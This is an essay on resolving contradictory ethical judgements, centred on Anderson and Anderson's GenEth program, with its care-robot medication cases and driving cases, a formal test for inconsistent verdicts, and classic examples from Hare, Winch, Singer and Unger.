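# Resolving contradictions among ethical judgements: new features versus differences of degree

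## Why cases that are alike cannot receive opposite verdicts

People usually hold firm opinions about particular ethical cases well before they hold a general rule that would produce those opinions. Some of these opinions conflict, because an action seems right in one case and wrong in another that looks the same in every morally relevant respect. Either one of the opinions is mistaken or the cases differ after all. They may differ in kind, where one case has a morally relevant feature that the other lacks, or in degree, where both have the feature and it is stronger in one. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson turned this idea into a working procedure, first as a proposal in 2009 and then as a computer program, GenEth, in 2013.

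A care robot reminds two patients to take their medicine, and both refuse. After a refusal, the robot can either notify a human overseer or let the matter rest. The first patient's medicine would make him slightly more comfortable, but he does not want it now, and the robot should leave him alone. The second patient's medicine would make her debilitating symptoms vanish. She does not want it now either, but the robot should notify the overseer. Both cases and their verdicts come from *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson's 2013 paper on the program. A verdict is the judgement that one of the two available actions is ethically preferable.

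In outline the two cases are the same, since a medicine would help the patient and the patient declines it. Nearly everyone will justify notifying someone in one case but not the other by saying that the second patient stands to lose far more. This answer comes so easily that we can overlook the requirement that makes it necessary, which is that cases sharing all their morally relevant properties must receive the same verdict. Without that requirement, one could hold that notifying is right in one case and wrong in the other without giving a reason.

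Zaibert (2021), in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, describes the appeal of treating like cases alike as so great that it "verges on the axiomatic, or on the platitudinous". Philosophers have defended the idea in two forms, universalizability and supervenience, which are easy to confuse. Neither implies as much as people sometimes hope.

### Universalizability

Universalizability concerns what people commit themselves to when they make a moral judgement. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that someone who judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for anyone whose nature and circumstances are similar in the relevant respects. R. M. Hare made the idea central to mid-twentieth-century moral philosophy with *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963).

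Hare argued from the meaning of moral words. Someone who calls a thing red must be ready to call red anything that resembles it in the relevant respect, because "red" has a descriptive meaning and a rule governs its use. Hare held that moral words also have descriptive meaning, so saying "she ought to" commits the speaker in the same way. He held that moral words prescribe as well, so anyone who sincerely accepts an "ought" accepts guidance for action. LeMasters argues in *Hare on Universalizability* that Hare's early argument is important because it combines descriptive rules with prescription.

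In an example from *Freedom and Reason*, a creditor wants to have his debtor jailed, but he himself owes money to a third man. If he judges that he ought to jail his debtor, he must accept that the third man ought to jail him. Most people then give up the judgement because they do not want to go to prison. A creditor so fanatical about debts that he accepts his own imprisonment is still consistent, and Hare conceded this about fanatics in general.

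Universalizability does not determine which verdict is right. Dowling (1990), in *Universalizability, Needs, and Moral Judgements*, reports that most philosophers take it to be a formal principle, which yields no moral conclusion without an added moral premise. Dowling argues that this leaves the rule looking trivial, since incompatible judgements can each satisfy it, and he tries to give it moral content by basing it on needs that all people share. On the usual, formal reading, a person who would notify the overseer after every refusal is as consistent as a person who would never do so. The thesis also does not specify which features of a case are morally relevant. Dowling points out that Hare's theory allows a person to treat "one ought not to look at hedgehogs by moonlight" as a moral judgement.

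Universalizability also does not require rules to be short or simple. Hare distinguished the universal from the general, and for him a rule with a page of conditions is still universal as long as it names no particular individual. "Notify the overseer when the patient would lose a considerable benefit, and otherwise do not" is universal in this sense. This allows the kind of repair the Andersons have in mind, in which a rule becomes more specific every time two cases turn out to differ.

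### Supervenience

Supervenience is a claim about moral properties themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. If a second embezzlement were exactly like this one, including how much was stolen and how, the trust customers placed in the manager, what he did with the money and everything that followed, it seems that it could not be right. The general claim is that no two possible actions can differ ethically without also differing in some other way.

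The argument for the general claim has two parts. The first is that the same holds for any example anyone tries, from genocide to insulting a neighbour's hat, and a single thesis covers them all more neatly than a long list. The second comes from Sidgwick, who observed that we have to accept some arbitrary facts in the physical world, but that among judgements of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation". People react in much the same way when they hear of the two patients, accepting different verdicts only if something explains the difference.

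Philosophers disagree about whether like cases must receive like verdicts only within a single possible world or across all of them. Weak supervenience requires this only within each world, so it allows rightness to depend on happiness in one world and on Kant's categorical imperative in another. Strong supervenience rules that out. The weak version is enough to catch inconsistent verdicts, because one can always imagine both patients in the same world.

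Another version, which James Klagge called "ascriptive" supervenience in 1988, concerns judgements. It holds that anyone who believes two circumstances are identical in all the underlying respects, and still treats them as ethically different, makes a mistake. A person can accept this without any view on whether moral facts exist, so it is the most convenient version for a procedure that starts from people's verdicts. Someone who has given opposite verdicts on two cases she described identically can still honestly reply that she never believed the cases were identical, and that her description left something out.

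The meaning of moral words may be what makes it true that cases that are alike cannot receive opposite verdicts. Hare thought that we would suspect anyone who denied this thesis of misusing language. Critics have replied that the thesis may simply be so obvious that the kindest explanation for someone who seems to deny it is that they are confused. The treatment of conflicting cases depends little on this dispute, because it only needs the thesis to be true.

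Two limits of supervenience matter more. The first is that it describes how moral and non-moral properties vary together but does not explain why they do. The entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports wide agreement among philosophers that the notion does not fully capture the sense of determination they care about.

The other limit is that the thesis, taken literally, is too easy to satisfy. Any two actual patients differ in something, such as age, bed number or the colour of a dressing gown. If any difference will do, opposite verdicts on two real cases never violate supervenience, and a person could defend them by citing the dressing gowns. The requirement people actually apply to one another is stricter, because it concerns *relevant* properties. Neither supervenience nor universalizability provides a test of relevance. Together they establish that a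 person who reaches opposite verdicts must identify a relevant difference, but finding one and showing that it is relevant takes moral judgement.

### Winch's objection

Peter Winch, in "The Universalizability of Moral Judgements" (1965), argued that two people may rightly reach different answers in the same case, using an example from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Vaughan (2025) retells the story in *Moral Particulars in Literature*. Claggart, Billy's superior on a warship, falsely accuses him of inciting the crew to mutiny. Unable to speak, Billy lashes out in frustration and kills him with the blow. Captain Vere must try the offence, and he condemns Billy under the military law he has sworn to uphold, although natural justice favours Billy, who is innocent of the charge that provoked him.

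Winch imagined himself in Vere's position and concluded that he could not have done what Vere did. He reached the opposite decision from the same considerations, without claiming to have noticed anything that Vere missed. He did not conclude that Vere was wrong, and he held that both decisions can be correct.

The exception covers only judgements of the form "this is what I ought to do", which a person makes when he is the one who has to act. Winch criticized Sidgwick because the universalizability thesis, in Winch's view, fails to distinguish these from other kinds of moral judgement.

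Kantians reply that the position is inconsistent, because "Billy ought to hang" and "Billy ought not to hang" contradict each other, and a judgement that is correct for one rational agent is correct for all. Winch could avoid the contradiction by making moral judgements relative to culture and period, but Vaughan notes that he declines to. However, Winch's two judgements are that Vere ought to convict and that Winch himself, in Vere's position, ought not to. These contradict each other only if what is correct for one agent is correct for all, which is the claim in dispute.

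Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, disputes what Winch's examples prove. She argues that we face a moral dilemma only when moral theory fails to supply an answer, and that the examples therefore do not show that universalizability plays no role. Vere's case supports her, since he does reach an answer and regards it as right for anyone in his post, not only for himself. This is a fair point about Vere, but it does not apply to Winch's judgement about himself.

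The most damaging reply is to include the agent in the description of the case. Sidgwick had already done so when he mentioned a person's "nature" alongside his circumstances. If Winch finds it morally impossible to condemn an innocent man and Vere does not, the two men differ, and if that difference is relevant, their cases were never alike. Winch's answer was that a person deciding what to do does not consult his own character as one more consideration, but finds out what he can and cannot do by deciding. This seems right as a description of deciding, but an onlooker who compares the two men afterwards can still count their characters among the differences.

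But if, as this reply allows, something as fine-grained as moral character can make two cases different, hardly any two people are ever in the same case, and the requirement to treat like cases alike will seldom apply. Zaibert similarly thinks the principle survives the challenge in a sense but does not fully defeat it. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends Winch's argument on the ground that nobody has successfully refuted it.

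We can leave the dispute open in the case of the two patients. There, one judge gives two verdicts on how a care robot should respond to a refusal, not on what she could bring herself to do. Even if Winch is right about Captain Vere, his exception does not extend to her.

### Several duties and no rule for ranking them

If morality came down to a single quantity, such as total happiness, one could add it up and compare, and opposite verdicts on similar cases would be rare. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, reject theories of this sort. They argue that act utilitarianism can justify sacrificing one person for a greater net good, while critics of Kant's ethics can accuse it of ignoring consequences. They look for a theory that combines elements of both and find it in the work of W. D. Ross.

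Ross held in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, not harming people, helping them and repaying favours, and that none of these is absolute. Each gives us a real reason to act, but another duty can override it in a particular situation. If keeping a promise would cause great harm, for example, the duty not to harm may take priority.

*How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) gives an example of conflicting duties. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend calls to say that her car has broken down some distance away and she needs a lift, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. The duty of fidelity supports cleaning the gutters, the duty of gratitude supports helping your friend, and the duty of beneficence supports both.

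Ross offered only intuition for deciding between conflicting duties. The Andersons find this unsatisfactory for people and useless for a machine. Some people will have no intuition about the case, others will have conflicting intuitions, and many will favour whichever duty lets them do what they want.

Ross's theory has a further problem, which bears on the two patients. Nothing prevents someone who settles conflicts between duties by intuition from deciding the same conflict one way this week and the other way next week, when nothing relevant has changed. The theory lacks a deciding principle, a general rule that determines which of two actions is preferable from how they compare on each duty. The Andersons hold that a theory of prima facie duties needs one to be consistent and complete. They proposed to extract the principle from cases on which ethicists already agree, an approach inspired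 by John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and verdicts on cases to fit each other.

A principle of this kind must give like cases the same verdict because it is a mathematical function. Let *p* be a case's profile, the list of numbers that records how the two actions compare on each duty, and let *f* be the principle, so that the verdict is *f*(*p*). A function returns only one output for each input, so no principle can produce opposite verdicts for two cases with the same *p*. At least one of the verdicts or descriptions has to change before any principle can fit both cases.

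### A difference in kind or a difference in degree

In the same 2009 article, the Andersons applied this reasoning to their plans for future research. Their earlier programs had used a fixed list of duties and a narrow scale for how strongly an action satisfies or violates each one. They now planned to start with only a commitment to at least one duty, and to expand the list and the scale through dialogue with ethicists. They would expand one or the other when two dilemmas appeared to have the same profile but ethicists recommended different actions. In that case, they wrote, either one of the dilemmas must contain a relevant feature that has not yet been identified, or the scale needs a wider range.

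The 2013 paper restates the alternatives as "a qualitative distinction or a quantitative difference". The gutters example illustrates both. Suppose you drive to your friend this Saturday, but next Saturday, after an identical promise and call, you stay and clean the gutters. Perhaps you owe her a favour this week but not next week. Gratitude is then present in only one case, so the cases differ in kind. Or perhaps you owe her the favour both times, but this week she is stranded on a dark road and next week outside a café. Her need is then present in both cases but much greater in the first, so the cases differ in degree.

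A description that lists features and records how strongly each is present can miss a difference by omitting a feature or by measuring a listed one too coarsely. These are more or less the only possibilities, because the description consists only of features and their degrees. (It can also contain a scoring mistake, which only needs correcting.) The boundary between the two is not firm, since the absence of a feature can be written as a degree of zero. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the description already includes the feature that differs.

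The 2009 passage assumes that the ethicists are right about both cases. Four years later, Anderson and Anderson say explicitly that the cases must differ if the verdicts are correct. A contradiction can therefore also be resolved by changing a verdict. GenEth compares each new case with the earlier ones, and when it finds two with the same features to the same degrees but opposite verdicts, it prompts the user to change one of the verdicts, add a feature, or widen the range of degrees for an existing feature. In the example of the two patients, the user might decide that the robot should have left the second patient alone too, look for a consideration present only in her case, or keep the same features and record that her medicine would do her far more good.

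## Describing cases in numbers and finding the contradictions

GenEth cannot compare two cases until someone has described them in whole numbers. Anderson and Anderson describe the scheme for doing this in a second paper on the program in 2014, whose main example is a car that can take control from its driver. Anyone can apply the scheme by hand, and its definitions are exact enough to provide a test for contradictions that works for any number of cases and duties.

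### From features to profiles

A feature is a morally relevant aspect of an action, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. Its degree is a whole number, positive when the feature is present and negative when it is absent. Every feature has a corresponding duty, either to minimise it (as with harm) or to maximise it (as with benefit). The duty also has a degree, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if the action violates it and zero if the duty is not involved. The duty's degree equals the feature's degree if the duty is to maximise the feature, and has the opposite sign if the duty is to minimise it. For example, an action with a harm of +1 scores −1 on the duty to minimise harm.

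We represent an action as a list of degrees, one for each duty, and a case pairs a preferred action with another action. For each duty, we subtract the other action's degree from the preferred action's to get a differential. These differentials form the case's profile. A differential of 2 means the preferred action does better on that duty by two, and −2 means it does worse by two.

In one of the driving cases, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The car should leave the driver in control. Both actions score +1 on preventing a collision and −1 on staying in lane, so these scores cancel out and both differentials are zero. Leaving the driver in control scores +1 on respect for the driver's autonomy and taking control scores −1, which gives a differential of 2.

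In another case, a bale of hay lies in the lane and the driver starts to brake, but a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it stops suddenly. Here the car should take control. Both actions violate the duty to prevent a collision, but taking control violates it less, scoring −1 compared with −2 for leaving the driver alone. The differential is therefore −1 − (−2) = 1.

The subtraction discards some information. An action that scores +1 against −1 gets the same differential as one that scores +2 against 0. Suppose the first pair contrasts preventing a harm with causing one, and the second contrasts preventing a severe harm with doing nothing. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than letting it happen may want different verdicts, but the profile doesn't distinguish the two cases. The medication cases avoid this problem because one action's score on each duty is always the negative of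 the other's.

A principle reads only the profile. It consists of one or more clauses, each of which sets a minimum differential for every duty, and meeting any one clause is enough. In symbols, the principle prefers action *a* to action *b* if there is at least one clause for which

Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁ and Δ*d*₂ ≥ *v*₂ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,

where Δ*d*₁ is *a*'s degree on the first duty minus *b*'s, and *v*₁ is the clause's minimum for that duty. A minimum can be negative, in which case the clause tolerates a loss on that duty up to a limit. If a minimum is as low as the range allows, the clause in effect ignores the duty.

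Clauses set minimums but never maximums, so doing better on a duty can never count against an action. This is a substantive moral assumption. Someone who believes that a bully's enjoyment makes bullying worse has to list the enjoyment as a separate feature with a duty to minimise it, not as a benefit.

### The four medication cases

Anderson and Anderson demonstrated the program in 2013 with four cases. In each case, the user must decide whether the care robot should notify the overseer. Cases 2 and 3 involve the two patients from the opening example. The table gives the profiles as the user first scored them on three duties: to minimise harm, to maximise benefit and to maximise respect for autonomy.

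| Case | Situation | Preferred action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient will come to harm without the medicine, and refuses it | Notify | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | The medicine would bring a small benefit, and the patient refuses it | Do not notify | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | The medicine would bring a considerable benefit, and the patient refuses it | Notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |
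| 4 | The medicine would bring a small benefit, and the patient does not respond at all | Notify | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In Case 1, notifying satisfies the duty to minimise harm (+1) and not notifying violates it (−1), so the differential is 1 − (−1) = 2. Notifying goes against the patient's refusal, so it scores −1 on respect for autonomy while not notifying scores +1, giving a differential of −1 − 1 = −2. Benefit is not involved in this case. In the other cases, even a small benefit produces a differential of 2, because the action that provides it scores +1 and the action that forgoes it scores −1.

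GenEth prompts the user for cases with the opposite verdict to those it already has, cases that contradict earlier ones, and cases involving duties not yet in its principle. After Case 1, it requested a case in which the robot should not notify, and the user supplied Case 2. From these two cases, the program derived the principle that an action is preferable if its differential on harm is at least 1, or if its differentials on harm and autonomy are both at least −1.

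Case 1 meets the first clause and Case 2 meets the second. The principle must also be false for each case when we swap the actions, since it would otherwise support the wrong action as well as the right one. Swapping the actions reverses the signs in each profile. Case 1 becomes (−2, 0, 2), which fails both clauses because of harm, and Case 2 becomes (0, 2, −2), which fails the first because of harm and the second because of autonomy.

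This principle did not include benefit, so GenEth prompted the user for a case in which the preferred action does better on benefit. The user entered Case 3, whose profile, (0, 2, −2), is the same one the principle previously had to reject.

### A test for contradictions

The subtraction always starts from the preferred action, so two cases that are alike but have opposite verdicts receive opposite profiles. GenEth checks for such pairs. Anderson and Anderson's definitions also imply a more general test.

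A principle *fits* a set of verdicts if it accepts each case's profile and rejects that profile with its signs reversed. **Some principle fits all the verdicts if and only if no two profiles, including one profile counted twice, add up to zero or less in every place.**

To prove the first direction, suppose that two profiles *p* and *q* add up to zero or less in every place. Then −*q* is at least as high as *p* in every place. A principle that fits must accept *p*, so *p* meets one of its clauses. Since clauses contain only minimums, −*q* meets the same clause, and the principle accepts it. But −*q* is the second case with its actions swapped, which the principle should reject, so no principle can fit both verdicts.

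For the other direction, suppose that no two profiles add up in this way. Then a principle with one clause for each case, using that case's profile as the minimums, fits all the verdicts. Every profile meets its own clause. If some reversed profile −*q* met the clause made from *p*, then −*q* would be at least as high as *p* in every place, so *p* + *q* would be zero or less in every place, which we have ruled out.

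The principle in the proof only shows that some principle fits the cases. It has as many clauses as cases, and GenEth searches for a more general principle.

For the medication cases there are ten sums to check, six for pairs of different cases and four for cases paired with themselves. Case 2 fails with Case 3 and again with Case 4:

(0, −2, 2) + (0, 2, −2) = (0, 0, 0).

The other sums all contain a positive number. For example, Cases 1 and 2 add up to (2, −2, 0), and a principle can separate them because harm is at stake in only one of them. Cases 3 and 4 have the same profile, but they also have the same verdict, so they don't contradict each other. In the dialogue, the user met the two conflicts one at a time and dealt with Case 3, by widening the scale for benefit, before entering Case 4.

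The general test also detects conflicts between cases that are not exact opposites. Suppose a fifth patient refuses a medicine with a barely noticeable benefit. The user scores notifying at +1 on benefit and not notifying at 0, leaves autonomy as before, and decides that the robot should notify. The profile is (0, 1, −2), and adding Case 2 gives (0, −1, 0). No earlier case has the same degrees, so a search for identical cases would miss the conflict. The two verdicts still contradict each other, because the robot would override a refusal for a tiny benefit but respect one when the benefit was larger.

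Any contradiction in a set of verdicts, however large the set, can be traced to a single case or a pair of cases. A program can therefore always show its user one or two cases and ask what is wrong with them, so the user never has to search the whole set for the source of the contradiction.

### Pairing a case with itself

Adding a profile to itself doubles every number, so the result is zero or less in every place exactly when the original profile is. In such a profile, the preferred action does no better than the other on any duty. To pass the test, the preferred action must therefore do better on at least one duty.

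GenEth's plausibility check has the same requirement. For each new verdict, the program checks that the preferred action satisfies at least one duty more fully, or violates it less, than the other action does. If it does not, the description contains no reason for the verdict.

Case 2 failed this check when the user first entered it, before autonomy was on the list of duties. The user named only one feature, benefit, and said that the preferred action lacked it. When the preferred action lacks a feature, GenEth infers a duty to minimise that feature, so it prompted the user to confirm a duty to minimise benefit. The user declined, and the program changed it to a duty to maximise benefit. That left a profile with a single entry, −2, meaning that the preferred action did worse on the only duty in the description.

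The user then explained that not notifying respects the patient's autonomy, which gave the profile a positive number. The user also went back and scored autonomy in Case 1, which is where its −2 comes from. The odd suggestion that benefit is something to minimise was enough to reveal the gap without a second case. Anderson and Anderson treat a wrong guess of this sort as a signal that the case needs a fuller description.

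The check can also catch data-entry errors. If a user entering Case 3 reverses the signs for benefit, the profile becomes (0, −2, −2), and no duty favours the preferred action. The check would miss the same error in a case where another duty also favours the preferred action.

### Why changing the weights does not help

No choice of weights for benefit and autonomy satisfies both Case 2 and Case 3, although a common reaction to them is that one duty should count for more than the other. Suppose we give each duty a weight, multiply each differential by its duty's weight and prefer the action with the higher total. Let *b* be the weight of benefit and *a* the weight of autonomy. Case 2 requires −2*b* + 2*a* to be positive, so autonomy must weigh more. Case 3 requires 2*b* − 2*a* to be positive, so benefit must weigh more.

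The same holds for any pair that fails the test. If two profiles add up to zero or less in every place, multiplying each place by a weight of zero or more keeps every sum at zero or less. The two weighted totals therefore add up to zero or less, so they cannot both be positive.

If benefit weighs more in Case 3 because the symptoms are debilitating, then its weight changes from one case to the next, and the description should include whatever explains the change.

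Weights are more useful for explaining why two people disagree. Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth can show whether ethicists who reach different verdicts disagree about the features of a case, their degrees or their relative weights. If one ethicist would respect the refusal in Case 2 and another would notify, they may weigh autonomy differently. Comparing weights does not help a single ethicist who has given opposite verdicts on the same profile.

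Weights are also less flexible than clauses. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe an earlier program called MedEthEx, which advises health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They rejected linear weights as not expressive enough to capture how duties relate to one another. We can see what weights miss from three invented profiles:

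(2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

Someone might reach these verdicts by always letting a large gain on one duty outweigh small losses on two others. No two of the profiles add up to zero or less in every place, so some principle fits the verdicts. But all three profiles add up to (0, 0, 0), so their weighted totals must add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

Some sets of cases don't need this flexibility. Simple weights fit all six driving cases in the 2014 paper, so the argument against weights has to rely on other cases. One set of weights that fits is 2 each for staying in lane and preventing imminent harm to people, and 1 each for preventing collisions, keeping to the speed limit and respecting the driver's autonomy.

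The three invented profiles also show that the test does not rule out circular preferences, because it checks only whether a principle of the published form exists. Anderson and Anderson describe the preference that a principle defines as transitive, which would allow a robot to sort a list of actions from best to worst, but the form of a principle does not guarantee this. Suppose three actions have the degrees *A* = (1, 0, −1), *B* = (−1, 1, 0) and *C* = (0, −1, 1). Subtracting *B* from *A* gives the first profile, *C* from *B* the second and *A* from *C* the third. Under a principle that fits the profiles, *A* is preferable to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, so a robot that has to choose among the three has no best option. Such a cycle cannot arise in the medication dilemma, because the robot has only two options.

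### Who assigns the numbers

People supply the numbers for the test, so whether it finds a contradiction can depend on how they score the cases. In Case 4 the patient has said nothing, yet the user gave notifying a −1 on respect for autonomy, the same score as for a patient who refuses. Another user might give both actions a zero because a silent patient has expressed no wish. The profile would then be (0, 2, 0), its sum with Case 2 would be (0, 0, 2), and there would be no contradiction.

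The test never compares a degree of harm with a degree of autonomy, because each place in a sum contains differentials for only one duty. If a user doubled every autonomy score in the table, the same pairs would fail. Users therefore need to judge which differences are larger within each duty, but they don't need an exchange rate between duties. Weighted totals do require one, and people find it much harder to say how much autonomy is worth one unit of comfort.

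A single degree still represents several things at once. In their 2006 work, Anderson and colleagues combined an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one level for each duty. The 2014 paper treats time and probability as factors that change a feature's degree, not as separate features. A small chance of severe harm and a near certainty of mild harm might then receive the same number. Two users who agree on all the facts may weigh probability against severity differently, and the profile will not show this difference.

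Arvan raises a deeper objection, about the feature words themselves, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*. A machine that follows a moral principle has to interpret words such as "harm" and "autonomy", and he thinks every way of doing this fails. If programmers fix strict meanings, the machine will sometimes act in ways that seem mechanical and inhuman. If they leave it free to interpret the words, it may find loopholes that justify terrible behaviour. If it learns the meanings from how people behave, it will also pick up human failings, with unpredictable results. Arvan says GenEth has the problem of strict meanings, since in the driving example harm amounts to collision and autonomy to leaving the driver in control.

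In Arvan's main example, two families who are old friends are driving side by side on a freeway when the car in front of the first family brakes suddenly. If the first family brakes too, a distracted driver will hit them from behind and cause a ten-car pile-up that could kill six people. The only way to prevent it is to steer into the other family's car, which would kill three young children. Arvan expects that a car governed by GenEth would almost certainly do this. He argues that many people would find the decision horrifying, partly because neither the families' friendship nor the distracted driver's negligence counts in it.

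The published driving principle does not support such a confident prediction. One clause favours any action that scores at least 1 better on preventing imminent harm, so it would favour steering into the other car if three deaths receive a better score than six. But another clause favours any action that scores at least 1 better on staying in lane, which favours not steering. The principle would then rank each action above the other. And if the scorer gives both outcomes the worst degree on the scale, the harm clause does not favour steering. (Arvan describes the numbers as recording only whether a feature obtains, but the scheme allows larger degrees, and the hay bale case uses them.) The example therefore supports his general worry better than his prediction, because the ranking depends on how someone scores the deaths.

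A user can partly address this worry by writing down what each degree means for a particular dilemma. Anderson and colleagues did this for MedEthEx in 2006. On the duty to avoid harm, −2 means that the action will probably cause the patient severe harm that could have been prevented, −1 means that it will probably cause some preventable harm, and 0 means that it is unlikely to cause or prevent harm. +1 means that it will probably prevent harm, and +2 that it will probably prevent severe harm. For respect for autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +1 if the health worker doubts that the decision is fully autonomous, and +2 if the health worker believes that it is. The program does not offer 0 or −2 for autonomy, because this dilemma always involves autonomy but never involves forcing treatment on anyone.

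Users of MedEthEx also answer a series of questions about the case, and the program derives the degree from their answers, so they do not have to choose a number directly. This should make the scoring more uniform, but users still have to interpret the case. A decision counts as fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Two nurses can still disagree about whether a patient's fear of surgery is irrational, but that disagreement is narrower than one about what autonomy is, and they have a better chance of settling it.

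Written meanings help less with Arvan's objection about which duties belong on the list. He points out that many Kantians would reject a duty to maximise the prevention of imminent harm, because they deny that morality is a matter of consequences. Anderson and Anderson answer that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. This limits where the procedure applies, and it leaves open how often ethicists agree on a verdict but reject each other's reasons for it.

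Another of Arvan's examples fits the procedure surprisingly well. Drivers sometimes leave their lane on purpose, with nobody around, to check whether something is wrong with the car. Arvan has done this himself, sees nothing unethical in it, and complains that GenEth would not allow it. In one of the six driving cases, a driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. The differentials for that case are 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy. If we score Arvan's driver the same way but decide that the car should not interfere, the differentials become −2 and 2. The two profiles add up to zero, so the test finds a contradiction, and the user has to look for what distinguishes a deliberate check from careless driving.

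Arvan would reply that such exceptions never run out and that nobody has agreed on a list of them. The procedure does not need a complete list in advance, since it adds a distinction only when two verdicts conflict. But someone has to think of the exception and enter it as a case. Until then, the car would take control from a driver who was only testing the steering.

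## Checking whether one of the verdicts is mistaken

Before we repair the description of two conflicting cases, we should check that both verdicts are right, because we assume they are when we add a feature or widen a range. GenEth cannot check this for us, and either repair removes the contradiction just as well when a verdict is wrong.

A new feature can remove any contradiction between two cases. Suppose two patients refuse the same medicine, which would bring each of them the same small benefit. A nurse decides that the robot should leave the first patient alone but notify the overseer about the second, who was rude to her this morning. The profiles for harm, benefit and autonomy are (0, −2, 2) and (0, 2, −2), which add up to zero. The nurse then adds a duty to discourage rudeness. Notifying scores +1 on this duty in the second case, and all other scores on it are 0. The profiles become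 (0, −2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, −2, 1), and their sum now contains a positive number, so some principle fits both verdicts. Any such principle overrides the refusals of rude patients, and nothing prompts the nurse to reconsider unless a later case conflicts with this one.

Changing a verdict is also risky. If both verdicts were right, changing one removes a real distinction, and the robot will treat a patient with debilitating symptoms like one with slight discomfort.

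### The drowning child and the distant child

Peter Singer gave the best-known pair of this kind in "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). In the first case, you pass a shallow pond where a child is drowning, and you can wade in and save the child, but doing so will ruin your new clothes. Nearly everyone thinks you must. In the second case, a child in a poor country will starve unless someone donates about as much as the clothes cost. Most people think it would be generous to donate but not wrong to spend the money on themselves.

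The pair does not quite fit GenEth's format, because most people would agree that donating is preferable to buying a luxury and deny only that they have to donate. The conflicting verdicts are about obligation, which the Andersons' scheme does not record, but we face the same choice between changing a verdict and finding a difference between the cases.

Singer changes one of the verdicts. He argues that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so, and he concludes that people in rich countries must give far more than they do. His opponents keep both verdicts and look for a relevant difference between the cases.

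Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe how people deal with such pairs in "Moral Reasoning on the Ground" (2012). They call the process moral consistency reasoning, and Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, explains its five steps with Singer's example:

1. We react to each case quickly and intuitively. We must save the drowning child but need not save the distant one.
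2. Slower deliberation tells us that the cases look alike although our reactions differ. It may also suggest a difference, such as distance, and we consult our intuition about whether distance matters in itself.
3. If distance does not seem to matter, we feel the inconsistency and want to resolve it.
4. We either revise the verdict that seems less tenable or propose another difference.
5. If we propose a difference, we test it on a new case and start again.

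One proposed difference is that only you can save the drowning child, whereas many people could help the distant one. Singer tested this by adding people who stand around the pond and do nothing. He argues that their failure to help does not release you from your obligation, so the number of possible helpers cannot justify the different verdicts.

A more promising difference is that we rarely come across drowning children, while appeals to help distant children never stop. Someone who gives every time a donation would save a child will eventually give away most of what he owns. This is a good reason to think the obligation has a limit, but it does not excuse someone who has given nothing so far.

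Peter Unger made the pair harder to explain away in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, you are driving a vintage car you lovingly restored. A bird-watcher who carelessly cut his leg while trespassing asks you to take him to hospital. He will lose the leg if you refuse, but his blood will ruin your upholstery, which will cost over $5,000 to repair. In the other, UNICEF writes to ask you for $100, and if you throw the letter away, more than thirty additional children will die. Most people condemn the driver who leaves the bird-watcher and excuse the person who ignores the letter.

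The obvious differences between these cases make the verdicts harder to reconcile, because the person who ignores the letter could do far more good at far less cost. Suppose we score the cases on two duties, to minimise harm to others and to minimise cost to oneself, and treat "you may keep the $100" as a verdict in favour of keeping it. The driver's profile might be (2, −2) and the letter's (−4, 1). These add up to (−2, −1), which is negative on both duties, so the verdicts contradict each other even though the cases are far from identical. A finer scale will not help, since one child's death is worse than a lost leg and $100 is less than $5,000 on any sensible scale, so we need a new feature to keep both verdicts.

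Unger considers many possible differences between the cases, including distance, whether you see the victim, and whether the need is a sudden emergency or a chronic one. He argues that none of them matters morally. He says we excuse ignoring the letter because the children's need is not conspicuous to us, and because a donation feels futile when so many others will remain in need.

This explanation gives us a reason to distrust one verdict in particular. But an opponent can use it to challenge the other verdict instead, since a conspicuous victim might make us demand too much of the driver. Unger's conclusion is more plausible than the reverse because hardly anyone is willing to say that you may let the child in the pond drown.

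### Choosing which verdict to change

Campbell and Kumar's example is a true story from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapses at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The family begins to nurse him, but the mother concludes that they must surrender him, because the Nazis will murder them all if they find him there. Her son Marius asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The idea of surrendering Marius repels them, and they can find no relevant difference between the two young men, so they decide to rescue Jan.

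The mother could also have become consistent by accepting that the Oslo family should give up her son. She changed her verdict on Jan because she was much more certain about Marius. Her certainty was not obviously good evidence, since it came from her love for her son, and a family in Oslo facing death would not share it. But her love may also have made her see what surrendering Jan would mean for him. Paulo adds that the comparison worked partly because she regarded Jan as a fellow Norwegian. If she had seen him as an outsider, the comparison might have changed nothing, although Marius could then have asked whether being an outsider was a good reason to treat Jan differently.

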